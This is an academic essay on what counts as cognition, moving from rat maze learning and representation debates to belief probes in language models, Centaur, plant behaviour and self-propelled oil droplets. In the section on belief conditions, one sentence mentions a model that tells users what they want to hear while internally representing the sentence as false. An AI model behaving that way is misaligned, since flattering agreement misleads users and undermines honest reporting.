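Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known version of the latent-learning experiment in 1930. Hungry rats ran a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions once a day. At each junction, one arm led onwards and the other was a dead end, and the experimenters counted each entry into a dead end as an error. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, a second group never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on.

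The rats that found food in the maze from the start made steadily fewer errors. The rats that never found food improved only a little, and for ten days the delayed group did much the same. The delayed group first ate in the maze on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth their errors dropped sharply, to about the level of the rats that had found food all along.

Tolman later wrote that the rats whose food was delayed had been building up a map during the unrewarded days and used it once they had a reason to. One meal can't have taught them the whole route, because the rats fed from the start had also eaten in the maze just once by their second day and still made many errors.

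The same result can be described without a map. The unrewarded days had already changed the rats' policy, and the change became visible when they found food. Let $w$ be one meal in the maze followed by a return to the start. A rat with ten earlier days in the maze, $e$, and a rat with none, $e'$, respond differently to the same recent inputs:

$$\pi_e(w) \neq \pi_{e'}(w).$$

This description is true, and anyone who believes in the map can accept it, but it only restates what happened. The map hypothesis also predicts the results of tests that Tolman and Honzik did not run. If someone blocks an alley, a rat with a map should take the best remaining route. If someone moves the food and lets the rat see where it now is, the rat should go directly there from a new starting point. A rat that had only stored one turn for each junction (left, right, right and so on) could have done just as well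 on the twelfth day, but it would fail both tests. So the 1930 result is good evidence that the rats had stored something before they were rewarded, but much weaker evidence that it was a map.

Tolman and two colleagues ran a test of this sort in 1946. Rats learned a roundabout route to food, and the experimenters then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. About a third of the rats chose the most popular path, which led almost to where the food had been. But a lamp stood near the food, so the rats may have been heading for the light instead.

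A defender of the behaviour-control view can correctly point out that detours and shortcuts are also behaviour, and that the rat's policy already includes what it would do if an alley were blocked. But a list of would-be responses gives no reason to expect that a rat which manages the detour will also manage the new starting point. We would expect this if the rat used a single store of information for both. Damage to that store would then spoil both abilities together, which is a prediction about the inside of the rat. This supports maps as an explanation of what rats do, but showing that a rat without a map would not be cognitive takes a further argument.

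### Error, absence and recombination

Suppose a commuter runs to platform 4, but her train is leaving from platform 6. Judged only as control of behaviour, this is a failure, since she misses the train. But someone who knows that she believes it leaves from platform 4 can also predict that she'll give a stranger the same wrong directions and be surprised by the empty track. One false internal state accounts for several mistakes. In one of the short statements by Bayne and colleagues, Richard Byrne recommends studying errors to discover how an animal codes what it knows, which he says biologists seldom do outside research on bird navigation. The coding matters because it limits what the animal can do with the information. An animal that codes cold only as something unpleasant can learn to avoid places where it was cold. If it codes cold as a point on a scale that runs up to very hot, it can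 look for ways to get warmer, such as huddling or exercise.

People can think about things that are not there. Bayne calls this stimulus independence and requires it of any creature with concepts. According to the argument from absence, an absent lion can't be affecting anyone's senses now, so if lions are guiding what someone does, something inside her must be standing in for them.

That argument is insufficient as it stands, because an absent thing can affect behaviour through a mere trace of the past. *E. coli*'s chemical tags depend on a past concentration, but few people would say that the cell is thinking about it. Lars Chittka, another contributor, requires "offline processing", in which an animal goes beyond what its senses currently deliver and can combine information from separate events. He counts it as cognition when an animal learns a shape through one sense and then recognises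 it through another. A simple trace would not explain this, because the animal has never responded to the shape through the second sense before.

Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrasebook might understand only one of these sentences, because the other might be missing from the book. They proposed that people understand both because the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. They objected that the neural networks of the time did not explain why people always have both abilities, since a designer could build a network that had either one without the other.

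The evidence that language models can systematically recombine what they know is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails when it needs "B is A". They also cite a 2023 argument by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni that neural networks can recombine what they know in this way. Even perfect recombination would not prove that a system's thoughts have parts, since a large enough phrasebook could list every sentence. But parts would explain why related abilities occur together, which would be a coincidence if the system relied on a phrasebook.

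### Whether representation belongs in the definition

In each of these arguments, the reason to posit representations is that they explain something. William Ramsey's *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (2017) objects that this makes it odd to include them in the definition of cognition. Ramsey regards the claim that cognition works by means of representations as an empirical hypothesis, and no experiment could support it or count against it if it were true by definition. Suppose biologists found that bees get home without using anything like a map or a stored direction. On Ramsey's approach, they would have discovered something about how one kind of cognition works. If representation were part of the definition, they would have to conclude that bees finding their way home had never been an example of cognition.

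One can reply that definitions sometimes come from discoveries. Chemists once held as a hypothesis that water is H₂O, and now they call nothing else water. But they could adopt that definition because the samples that everyone called water turned out to have the same composition. To do the same, cognitive scientists would first have to find representations in all the cases that everyone agrees are cognitive, and Ramsey wants to leave open whether they will.

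Ramsey also warns that insisting on representations everywhere will leave a notion of representation too weak to explain anything. The homeostat shows how easily this happens. With one unit acting on itself, the magnet settles only if $s\,u$ is negative. Once it has settled, $u$ and $s$ must have opposite signs, so the switch carries perfect information about which way round the experimenter connected the lead. The switch also determines what the magnet does. Just after someone reverses the lead, the switch is still set for the old connection and in that sense is "wrong". If these properties are enough for representation, the homeostat has one, and the view no longer excludes the machine it was supposed to exclude.

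A stricter notion of representation has to meet what Ramsey calls the "job description challenge", which Williams explains as the demand to show that a state's being a representation explains what the system does. The homeostat fails this test, because the currents and coils explain everything it does, and saying that the switch stands for the lead adds nothing. The walker's memory has a better claim, because its content helps explain why she turns behind the church when she wants water and avoids that way when the stream floods. Williams notes that such scepticism is rarely global. Someone can think that scientists call too many things representations and still think that some processes involve real ones.

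Another reply is that cognition exists to guide action. Williams traces this idea to the American pragmatists and describes a modern version in which the brain's basic job is control, meaning that it keeps the organism's important variables within a suitable range. Some researchers who hold this view want cognitive science to use the concept of representation much less, or to drop it. Williams accepts the view but does not think this follows from it. The view casts doubt only on the idea that the brain builds a detached, neutral copy of the world. The map of the London Underground distorts distances and leaves out nearly everything above ground, yet passengers use it to change trains. An internal state could likewise represent only what matters to one creature's actions. A control system may therefore use representations, and a theorem shows that, under certain conditions, very general agents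 must contain world models. Still, the theory that cognition requires representations needs evidence that a particular system uses them.

### Four conditions for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, have made the representational view specific enough to test on language models. They ask what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief, and they begin by explaining why the usual behavioural methods don't work. Economists can find out how likely someone thinks rain is by paying her for her forecast. If she announces a probability $x$, she receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it rains and $1-x^2$ if it stays dry. If she really thinks the probability is $p$, her expected payment is

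$$p\left[1-(1-x)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-x^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $x = p$. With $p = 0.7$ she expects 79 cents if she says 0.7, and 70 cents if she claims to be certain. So honesty pays, provided that she wants the money. A language model can't receive any, and it's unclear whether it would care. Researchers can, however, read and change its internal activations, and they can restart it with no memory of earlier questions.

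Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation of truth. They look inside language models because they think the evidence is better there than in behaviour. One of their reasons, in 2024, was that language models did no long-term planning. That reason is weaker now. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a goal into smaller ones, run tests and revise their plans when something fails.

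Their first condition is accuracy. On questions where the model ought to know the answer, what a probe reads from the model as "true" should mostly be true. This is hard to establish. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method whose probes had sorted common facts with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". The probes had picked up some other property that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences.

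Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be consistent with each other. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as equally true. Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. A model that used the same internal direction for cities and numbers, but with the sign reversed, would fail this condition. The last condition, use, requires the marking to help determine the model's output.

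Behaviour alone can show only part of how a model represents truth. An experimenter who asks enough questions can find out whether a model's answers are accurate and coherent, though a model that tells users what they want to hear may internally represent a sentence as false and still agree with it. Behaviour can also show that a model is equally reliable about cities and numbers, but only internal evidence can show whether it represents truth in the same way for both. Testing whether the model uses these representations takes both kinds of evidence, because the experimenter has to change the representation, keep the prompt the same and see whether the output changes.

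### How recent work judges language models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with probes. In large models they found strong accuracy and moderate coherence, and training on diverse data gave directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. To test use, they steered the models by pushing activations along these directions, which reliably changed the models' later behaviour. They take the results to support the view that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. The steering result matters most for the representational view because it shows that the model's output depends on the state the probe found. It doesn't quite show that the state is a belief, since steering a state that marked what the model was prepared to assert would also change the output.

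Friedman and Duede (2026) make a similar point in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A barrister may accept throughout a trial that her client is telling the truth. The acceptance guides what she says in court, fits with her other claims and covers many subjects, so it could meet much the same conditions as a belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Someone who wants to know whether the barrister believes her client might ask whether she would lend him money. Friedman and Duede think present probes are too coarse to make such distinctions, and they want researchers to observe models in many contexts while also using internal tools. It seems a researcher could run a probe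 while varying the stakes, but as they point out, designing the right data would be a research project in itself.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that needs no probe. If a model acts as if it has a belief, a single number, the strength of that belief, should be enough to predict its answers to a range of questions. For example, when a model assesses a patient for kidney disease, its estimate of the risk and its advice on whether to order a test should both fit one underlying probability. The paper applies this idea to kidney disease screening, to forecasts of social science experiments, and to Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. A model could pass with any internal organisation that produced the right pattern of answers, so passing would support the claim that it behaves as a believer would, but would not test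 uniformity.

Even a behavioural test of this sort depends on assumptions about how beliefs ought to connect with actions. Wilder observes in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that any behaviour makes sense if the observer attributes strange enough beliefs and preferences. For example, a man might leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet. Wilder concludes that attributing beliefs is useful only relative to some standard of what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances, although people never fully meet such standards either.

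Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations, which carry information about the world, affect what the models do and partly mirror the structure of what they represent. But they leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. In their view, the most serious reason for doubt is that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. One possible response is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. Instability is also a problem for the representational view, because a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another hardly plays the role of a belief.

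*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that the same questions arise for animals and infants. But similar behaviour need not be equally good evidence in each case. An infant's brain is much like an adult's, which is some reason to explain their searches for a hidden toy in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein note that language models have neither a human-like brain nor a shared evolutionary history with people. That reason therefore does not apply when a model correctly answers a question about a hidden toy.

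## The case that cognition is a kind of internal process

The similarity between an infant's brain and an adult's, and others like it, matter most on the mechanistic view of cognition, which holds that behaviour is evidence of cognition but that the process producing the behaviour is what makes a system cognitive. Cognition is then more like measles, whose symptoms are evidence of an infection, than like being a good swimmer, which is just a matter of how well someone swims.

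In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner develops the view in detail. He thinks internal representations are the most plausible explanation of how animals pass psychologists' tests for cognition. But he treats this as a hypothesis that could turn out false, so he avoids Ramsey's objection to building representation into the definition of cognition.

### Eight things that psychologists test for

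Buckner rejects definitions that count anything as cognitive if it passes certain behavioural tests, because they ignore how it passes them. He also rejects definitions based on a type of model, such as networks of probabilities or rules that operate on symbols. Models of these types can describe almost any sensible inference, so the definitions exclude very little.

Buckner starts instead from the tests of comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species. These psychologists test whether an animal's behaviour is cognitive or comes from something more rigid, such as a reflex or a simple association. Working backwards from the tests, Buckner identifies eight abilities that the psychologists are looking for.

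| Ability | An example |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to context | Vervet monkeys in the treetops run out of the tree when they hear an eagle alarm. Those in the bushes take deeper cover. |
| Fast learning on new problems | Monkeys that have solved many two-object puzzles learn to use the first trial of a new one to work out what matters. |
| Forming classes | Pigeons that have seen many triangles respond much less as soon as a shape stops being a triangle, however similar it looks. |
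| Grasping abstract relations | Pigeons that can tell "all the same" from "one different" still can when every icon is new. |
| Combining senses | Horses look longer if they see one companion leave and then hear a different one call from that direction. |
| Inhibition | An animal drops a learned choice after the experimenter reverses which option pays. |
| Putting things in order | An animal that has learned about neighbouring items in a series chooses correctly between items that are not neighbours. |
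| Forming expectations | Rooks look longer at a picture of an object floating above a platform than at one of it resting there. |

A process can be cognitive without all eight, but one or two are not enough. For example, a rat that falls ill after eating can very quickly learn to avoid a taste. But this kind of learning is largely confined to tastes and nausea, and the rat apparently cannot suppress the aversion quickly when circumstances change. Buckner therefore does not count it as cognitive.

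### Why the list is not the definition

Buckner compares cognition to metal. People could recognise metals long before anyone could explain them, because metals tend to be shiny, dense and good at conducting heat and electricity. Scientists later found that these properties occur together because the outer electrons of metal atoms can move freely through the material. They can now use that structure to classify doubtful cases. Mercury is a metal although it is liquid at room temperature, and graphite is not one although it shines and conducts electricity.

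Buckner takes the general idea from the philosopher Richard Boyd, who held that the members of a natural kind share many properties because a common mechanism keeps them together. If cognition is such a kind, the eight abilities are its symptoms, and psychologists can revise the list by dropping any ability that turns out to have an unrelated cause. On this view, cognition is whatever shared process remains after psychologists have finished checking tests and mechanisms against each other.

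There may be no single process behind cognitive abilities. Across many birds and mammals, species that are good at using tools also tend to be good at innovating, imitating and reversing what they have learned. If these abilities came from separate processes competing for the same resources, animals that are good at one might be worse at another, but researchers have rarely found this. In mammals, damage to the hippocampus and neighbouring areas impairs many of the eight abilities. However, hippocampus size accounts for only 11.5% of the variation in cognitive ability, and some neuroscientists think that most cognitive abilities depend on networks spread across the whole brain. Buckner considers the evidence inconclusive but encouraging. If it went against him, he would have no single process by which to define cognition, whereas the behaviour-control view does not depend on such a process.

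### A test that a simpler process could pass

Suppose an experimenter teaches a pigeon to choose between pairs of coloured keys. The pigeon gets a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D together for the first time. A pigeon that has worked out the order of the five keys should choose B.

A pigeon that only tallies rewards should have no preference between B and D, because each is rewarded in one of its two pairs and so has a value of 0.5. Psychologists have therefore long taken a preference for B as evidence of reasoning about order.

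However, a small addition to the tally gives the same result. Suppose each key also picks up a tenth of the value of the winning key beside it. B has appeared beside A, which always pays, and D has appeared beside C, which pays half the time. Then

$$V(B) = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.6, \qquad V(D) = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.55,$$

and the pigeon chooses B without having put anything in order.

A further experiment could distinguish the two processes. If the experimenter gives ten times as many trials of D against E as of the other pairs, D is the rewarded choice in ten of every eleven trials that include it, and its value rises above 0.9. A pigeon using the tally would then choose D over B, but a pigeon that knows the order would still choose B.

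Michael Frank and colleagues built a more elaborate model of this kind, a neural network inspired by the hippocampus, and offered it as an alternative to the idea that animals reason about order. Buckner doubts that it is an alternative, because the network succeeds by storing combinations of stimuli, and a system that can do that should also have many of the other seven abilities. He thinks the network may describe a cognitive process in more detail instead of showing that none is needed. There is no similar reason to think the simple tally with transfer describes a cognitive process, because nothing about it suggests that it would pass the other tests.

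These tests are behavioural, like the tests for a map in rats, so a defender of the behaviour-control view can accept them. But the experimenter thought of the extra D trials only because she had two processes in mind. The two views still disagree about a system that would pass every test by some unrelated process, such as Ned Block's imagined machine that converses by looking up stored replies.

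### Flexible behaviour and complex processes

Many researchers assume that the more flexibly an animal behaves, the more complex its cognition is. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that this assumption needs defending. The article calls behaviour flexible if experience can keep changing the rules that govern it throughout the animal's life. By this standard, an animal with many fixed responses is versatile but not flexible. Complex cognition, such as planning or understanding what others believe, is a separate idea, and a simple process might also produce flexible behaviour.

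Chimpanzees, for example, are very good at predicting what other chimpanzees will do. They may understand that others have beliefs and desires, or they may only have learned which visible cues precede which actions. Decades of experiments have not settled which. Many psychologists prefer the second explanation because it is simpler, but according to the article, evolution often produces complicated mechanisms. Two processes that give the same result in one experiment may also differ greatly over the rest of an animal's life. The article therefore recommends looking at other evidence, including the animal's brain and how varied its environment is. Spotted hyenas can solve a puzzle box that striped hyenas cannot. Spotted hyenas also have a more complex social life and a larger front part of the brain, and all this evidence together supports complex cognition better than the puzzle box result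 alone.

All of this is compatible with the behaviour-control view. Flexibility, as the article uses the term, is close to behaviour change, to which the view adds control. The view makes no claim about complexity. The article defines cognition broadly, as any processing of information that helps an organism interact with its environment, so a chimpanzee that only reads cues is still cognitive by that definition. The objection therefore applies to inferring from flexible behaviour that chimpanzees understand beliefs, but not to inferring only that they are cognitive.

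But this reply makes the behaviour-control view less useful to psychologists, because they mainly want to know which kind of chimpanzee they are studying. The view counts both kinds as cognitive and distinguishes them only if they would act differently in some situation.

The article also allows a cause to become part of a definition once the evidence for it is overwhelming. Biologists now define an adaptation as a trait that natural selection has shaped, but they could do this only after establishing that natural selection produces such traits. Buckner hopes for a similar result in the study of cognition, but no one has yet identified the process that would define it.

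### Centaur and the two-step game

AI researchers face the same problem when a model behaves like the people in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on transcripts of more than ten million human choices from 160 experiments. Given the transcript of a session so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice. Its makers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

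In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accept that Centaur predicts choices well but deny that this makes it a good model of how people think. They distinguish functional models, which reproduce only a system's outputs, from structural models, which also reproduce the process that generates them. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the assumption that if a machine's answers match people's, the theory that explains people's answers also explains the machine's.

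One test of the claims about Centaur used a game in which the player chooses one of two rockets and then trades with one of two aliens on the planet where it lands. Each rocket goes to its usual planet 70% of the time, and each alien's chance of giving treasure slowly changes. Suppose a rocket lands on its unusual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same rocket again, while one who uses a model of the game will switch, because the other rocket usually goes to that planet. People use a mix of both strategies.

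If a system gives probability $p_t$ to the choice that the person actually made at decision $t$, its score over $T$ decisions is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t.$$

Lower is better, and tossing a coin scores 0.693. The last column below converts each score into the constant probability that would produce it.

| System | Score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
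| Llama 4 Maverick, with game information | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with game information | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with game information | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with game information | 0.58 | 56% |
| Standard psychological model of the game | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, without Centaur's extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, without the rewards | 0.669 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, without the rewards | 0.688 | 50% |

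The general models came close to Centaur without special training on psychology experiments, but they had information that no human player has. The text they could retrieve listed, for each trial, where each rocket would go and which aliens would give treasure. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards from that text, the two models they retested did little better than chance.

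The researchers also describe the comparison as only approximate, because they estimated the general models' probabilities by asking for each decision 150 times, whereas Centaur's come directly from the model. The difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant ($p \approx 0.095$), but that does not show the two are equally good.

So the experiment shows that a good average score can come from something quite unlike the way a person plays, but not that any capable language model can predict people as well as Centaur from a simple prompt. The finding counts against relying on average scores more than against behavioural tests in general. Removing the rewards was a behavioural test, and it revealed what the general models depended on without anyone looking inside them. Another behavioural test would be to swap the rockets' usual destinations halfway through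 and see how quickly a system adjusts.

The score does not measure cognition in the behaviour-control view's sense, either. A system can predict a person's choices without controlling anything, just as a commentator can predict a chess player's moves without playing. To test for cognition in that sense, an experimenter would let the system play for itself and see whether it keeps finding treasure as the aliens change.

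Evidence about the brain can also be weak. Centaur's makers reported that its internal activity became more closely aligned with human brain activity after its extra training. Da Pelo and colleagues had general models write down predicted activity for 14 brain regions at each step of the game. The best model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with real brain scans. But the instructions included an example of the expected activity, and the same regions tend to be the most active each time, so a model could do well largely by copying the example. This method differs too much from the one used with Centaur to compare the results directly, but it shows that a high correlation may be weak evidence of how a system works.

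Da Pelo and colleagues then compared Centaur with four features that theories attribute to people playing the game. They credited it with keeping information available between a choice and its reward. They marked it down on the other three because its weights do not change during play, its memory is not limited to three or four items, and it has no explicit mechanism for combining the rockets' likely destinations with the value of each planet. They based the last judgement on Centaur's design, noting that it produces its answer in a single pass through the network and that behaviour resembling planning merely emerges from this. But that does not settle what the network computes during the pass.

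### "Just" predicting the next word

A low-level description can be true and still leave out what matters. Critics commit the redescription fallacy when they treat the goal of a language model's training as a full account of what the model does. Millière and Buckner add that these critics also ignore later stages of training, in which developers adjust the model for purposes other than predicting text.

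Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, answer such critics with a joking comparison. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". This does not show that people cannot think, because a simple goal can produce a complicated system. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exact. Human ancestors may have lived in a richer environment than language models' training text, and they had to compete for resources. These differences might explain why evolution produced thinking and predicting text did not, but that explanation needs evidence. Several well-known theories also hold that the human brain is largely a machine for making predictions, and their supporters do not conclude that people lack cognition.

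The same reasoning applies to the objection that a language model is "just multiplying numbers". Nerve cells just pass chemical and electrical signals to each other, yet people can make plans. On the mechanistic view, someone who denies that a language model is cognitive has to say which process is missing and give evidence that it is. One sort of evidence is that a model solves a problem but fails when the wording changes slightly, which suggests that it relied on something superficial. Another is that the training data contained the answers. A model's ability to suggest plausible chess moves is less impressive if it has read thousands of games. Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see which abilities it loses.

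Hussain and colleagues argue only that neither a simple training goal nor being a machine rules out cognition. They do not claim that language models are cognitive, and they do not define cognition. To make progress, they advise concentrating on what researchers can observe, with clear tests that apply equally to people and machines. This advice is closer in spirit to the behaviour-control view than to the mechanistic one, although their argument is useful to both.

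### How similar is similar enough?

If cognition is a kind of process, a machine is cognitive only if its process is of the same kind as an animal's. Any two processes can be described vaguely enough to count as alike or in enough detail to count as different. Da Pelo and colleagues quote an old joke that the best model of a cat is another, "or preferably the same, cat". They see functional and structural models as two ends of a scale, and say that researchers have to choose a suitable level of detail.

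Their own choice suits their purpose, which is to find out whether Centaur can help explain how people make decisions. For that purpose, it matters that people can hold only three or four items in mind and Centaur can hold far more. But this difference is a poor reason for calling Centaur less cognitive. A woman with the unusual ability to hold a hundred items in mind would be no less cognitive than anyone else. Da Pelo and colleagues also compare AI systems to aeroplanes, which fly by different mechanisms from birds. Aeroplanes still fly, even though they may not explain how birds do.

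Mechanistic philosophers often want the parts of a process to be physical parts, usually of the brain, which would exclude machines from the start. *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* (García, Salcedo-Gómez and Vázquez-del-Mercado, 2024) instead classifies cognitive capacities by what their parts do and how they interact. In one well-known theory, working memory has a store for sounds, another for images, a temporary store for information from both, and a controller. A system with parts that did these jobs would have working memory whatever the parts were made of. But the classification still depends on how much detail the definition includes. A language model that keeps a whole conversation available in one place has no separate stores for sounds and images. It has working memory if that means keeping information available for the current task, but not if the four parts are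 essential.

Buckner's theory suggests choosing the description that covers as many systems as possible while still explaining why the abilities on his list go together. "Learns from rewards" is too vague, because it fits both the pigeon that knows the order of the keys and the one with the tally, which would respond differently to the extra D trials. A description in terms of the mammalian hippocampus may be too detailed, because octopuses and bees also show several of the abilities, and researchers think their brain structures, though different, are organised in a similar way. Buckner accepts that these animals may remain borderline cases, like mercury among the metals.

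On this approach, the choice of detail depends partly on which abilities occur together, not only on the researcher's interests. Behaviour also has a larger role than the comparison with measles suggested, because psychologists use it to find out whether they have described the process at the right level. Buckner allows that an artificial agent could have the right sort of process, but the evidence that the eight abilities occur together comes from animals. A language model might do well on analogies but badly at dropping a rule that no longer works, so its success at the first would be a poor guide to its performance on the second. Researchers would have to give the same models many different tests to find out whether the abilities occur together in machines too.

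## Which systems each definition admits, and whether one definition is needed

Buckner's list of abilities excludes a rat that has learned to avoid a taste. Behavioural definitions, by contrast, admit nearly everything, according to their critics. If adapting to its surroundings makes a system cognitive, then plants are cognitive, and perhaps some drops of oil are too. Whether this objection is fair depends on what plants and oil drops do, and on what the behavioural definition requires.

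### What plants do

Fred Adams compares a plant to a garage door with a sensor that stops it from closing on a car. The door detects something and reacts in the one way its makers built in. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply with experiments in which plants respond less rigidly. In one, researchers divided each pea plant's roots between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a varying supply. If the steady pot held enough for the plant to live on, the plant grew more root there. If it held too little, the plant grew more root in the variable pot, which might supply enough. In another experiment, a creeping plant grew upright among simulated short neighbours, grew larger leaves among tall, dense ones, and spread sideways among tall, sparse ones.

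These results count against the garage-door comparison, but on the behaviour-control view they don't show that plants are cognitive. A pea with a rich pot and a pea with a poor one receive different inputs, so one fixed rule could produce both patterns of growth. The difference in growth would then be a response, whereas the view requires a controlled change in response. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo themselves warn that some of the rules may be simple. Roots that grow down towards a salty layer turn upwards before they touch it, which may mean only that the response to salt overrides the response to gravity.

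A mallow called *Lavatera cretica* is a better candidate. Its leaves turn during the night to face where the sun will rise, and they keep doing so for several days if the plant cannot track the sun. In the dark, the direction they turn presumably depends on where the sun rose before. If an experimenter moved the light and the leaves later turned to the new side at night, this would be controlled change, though of a narrow kind.

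In *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, Lee describes a learning experiment on *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when disturbed. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped mimosas 15 centimetres, which did not harm them. After several falls the plants stopped folding their leaves, and the effect lasted for some time. The plants still folded their leaves when shaken, which suggests that tiredness was not the cause. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that the plants had habituated, meaning that they responded less because a harmless stimulus kept recurring.

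The same fall had one effect at first and another later, so this is behaviour change. To show that it is controlled, an experimenter could damage the leaves of half the plants after every fall. If those plants stopped folding as soon as the undamaged ones, the decline would be more like the weakening of a door spring. Gagliano and colleagues already have some evidence against that explanation. Folded leaves catch less light, which does more harm when light is scarce, and they found that the decline was stronger in plants kept in dim light.

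Their 2016 experiment on pea seedlings would be more persuasive if its result could be replicated. Each seedling grew in a Y-shaped maze. For three days, a fan blew before a light came on. The fan was in the same arm as the light for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. The experimenters then ran the fan alone, and reported that its position influenced which arm trained seedlings grew into, but not untrained ones. If so, the two trained groups had learned opposite responses to the same fan, each suited to where the light would be, as controlled change requires. But in 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the procedure with more plants and a blinded analysis, and did not find the effect. Gagliano and colleagues disputed Markel's conclusion, and Lee treats the question as open.

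A successful replication would not persuade Adams. He says that anticipation is cognitive only if it involves representations of the future, which the mallow presumably lacks. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo accuse him of confusing the anticipation that needs explaining with what explains it. This seems unfair, because someone who defines cognition by its causes can agree that the mallow anticipates the sunrise but deny that the anticipation has the right kind of cause.

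The representational view excludes plants on present evidence. Lee points out that botanists rarely explain what plants do by computation over representations, and that when they describe plants as "computing", they often mean only that a computer model fits. But the exclusion depends on a strict notion of representation. A notion loose enough to include the homeostat's switch would also include whatever in the mallow stores the direction of sunrise.

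On the mechanistic view, plants are cognitive if they have the right sort of process, and some of their processes are strikingly similar to those of animals. A Venus flytrap closes only if something touches its trigger hairs twice in quick succession. The first touch leaves an electrical charge that can last up to twenty seconds. A second touch takes the charge past a threshold and sets off an action potential, the kind of electrical pulse that nerve cells use. However, heart muscle produces action potentials too. Buckner would want evidence that one process gives plants several of his eight abilities, and nobody has yet provided it.

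### Oil drops that solve mazes

Active materials are synthetic and self-propelled, and some follow gradients and avoid obstacles. In *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer discuss the drops of oil that Martin Hanczyc and colleagues put into strongly alkaline water. The oil contains a fuel that turns into an acid on contact with water. The reaction disturbs the surface tension and sets the oil circulating, which brings more fuel to the surface and pushes the drop along. The drop can follow a gradient of acidity, and it avoids the trail of waste it leaves behind.

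Droplets can find the shortest way through a maze if an experimenter puts a suitable chemical at the exit. The chemical spreads back through the passages, and its gradient is steepest along the shortest route. The droplet follows the gradient without needing a map, so solving a maze is poor evidence of a map unless the experimenter has ruled out cues like this.

On the behaviour-control view, following the gradient is only a response. Avoiding the trail need not involve memory, because water with waste in it is a different input from clean water. If an observer counts the trail as part of the system, then the system does respond differently to a place where it has been. Even so, there is no sign of control, because the drop would avoid its trail whether or not this did it any good.

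A slime mould, a single-celled organism, also leaves a trail as it looks for food. It avoids the trail, which saves it from searching the same ground twice, but stops avoiding it when there is no fresh ground left. The drops show no such flexibility. Brancazio and Meyer explain the difference by saying that the slime mould's behaviour serves its needs. That may well be right, but an observer could also discover the difference by watching what each does when it runs out of fresh ground.

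Brancazio and Meyer count behaviour as cognitive if it links sensing with movement and serves the system's existential needs, regardless of the system's internal workings. They exclude the drops. Matthew Egbert is more sympathetic to the drops, noting that a drop moves towards conditions that speed up the reaction driving it, so its movement appears to help sustain it. Brancazio and Meyer answer that the movement comes from chemistry at the surface, not from the whole drop, and that any benefit is accidental. But this answer relies on how the drop works, which their definition was supposed to be neutral about.

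The other two views exclude the drops more easily, because nothing in a drop represents the exit of the maze in a way that helps explain where the drop goes. The process that moves it also gives no reason to expect any of the other abilities Buckner describes.

Patrick McGivern argues that scientists who use droplets as minimal models of cognition must also accept them as cognitive. A very simple model of a fluid explains how fluids flow because the model itself flows, and he thinks a droplet that explains cognition should likewise be cognitive. Brancazio and Meyer reply that cognitive behaviours, unlike flows, don't all share a few essential features. A model can still be useful if it shows what a behaviour does *not* need, as the droplet does for maze-solving.

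### Can the definition be tightened?

The requirement of controlled change excludes oil drops and many of the more impressive things that plants do, but it admits bone, which few people would call cognitive. Bone thickens under repeated strain and thins without it, which keeps the strain within a range. A tennis player therefore has thicker bone in her racket arm than in the other, and a blow to that arm bends the bone less than the same blow once did. This is a controlled change, so it meets the requirement.

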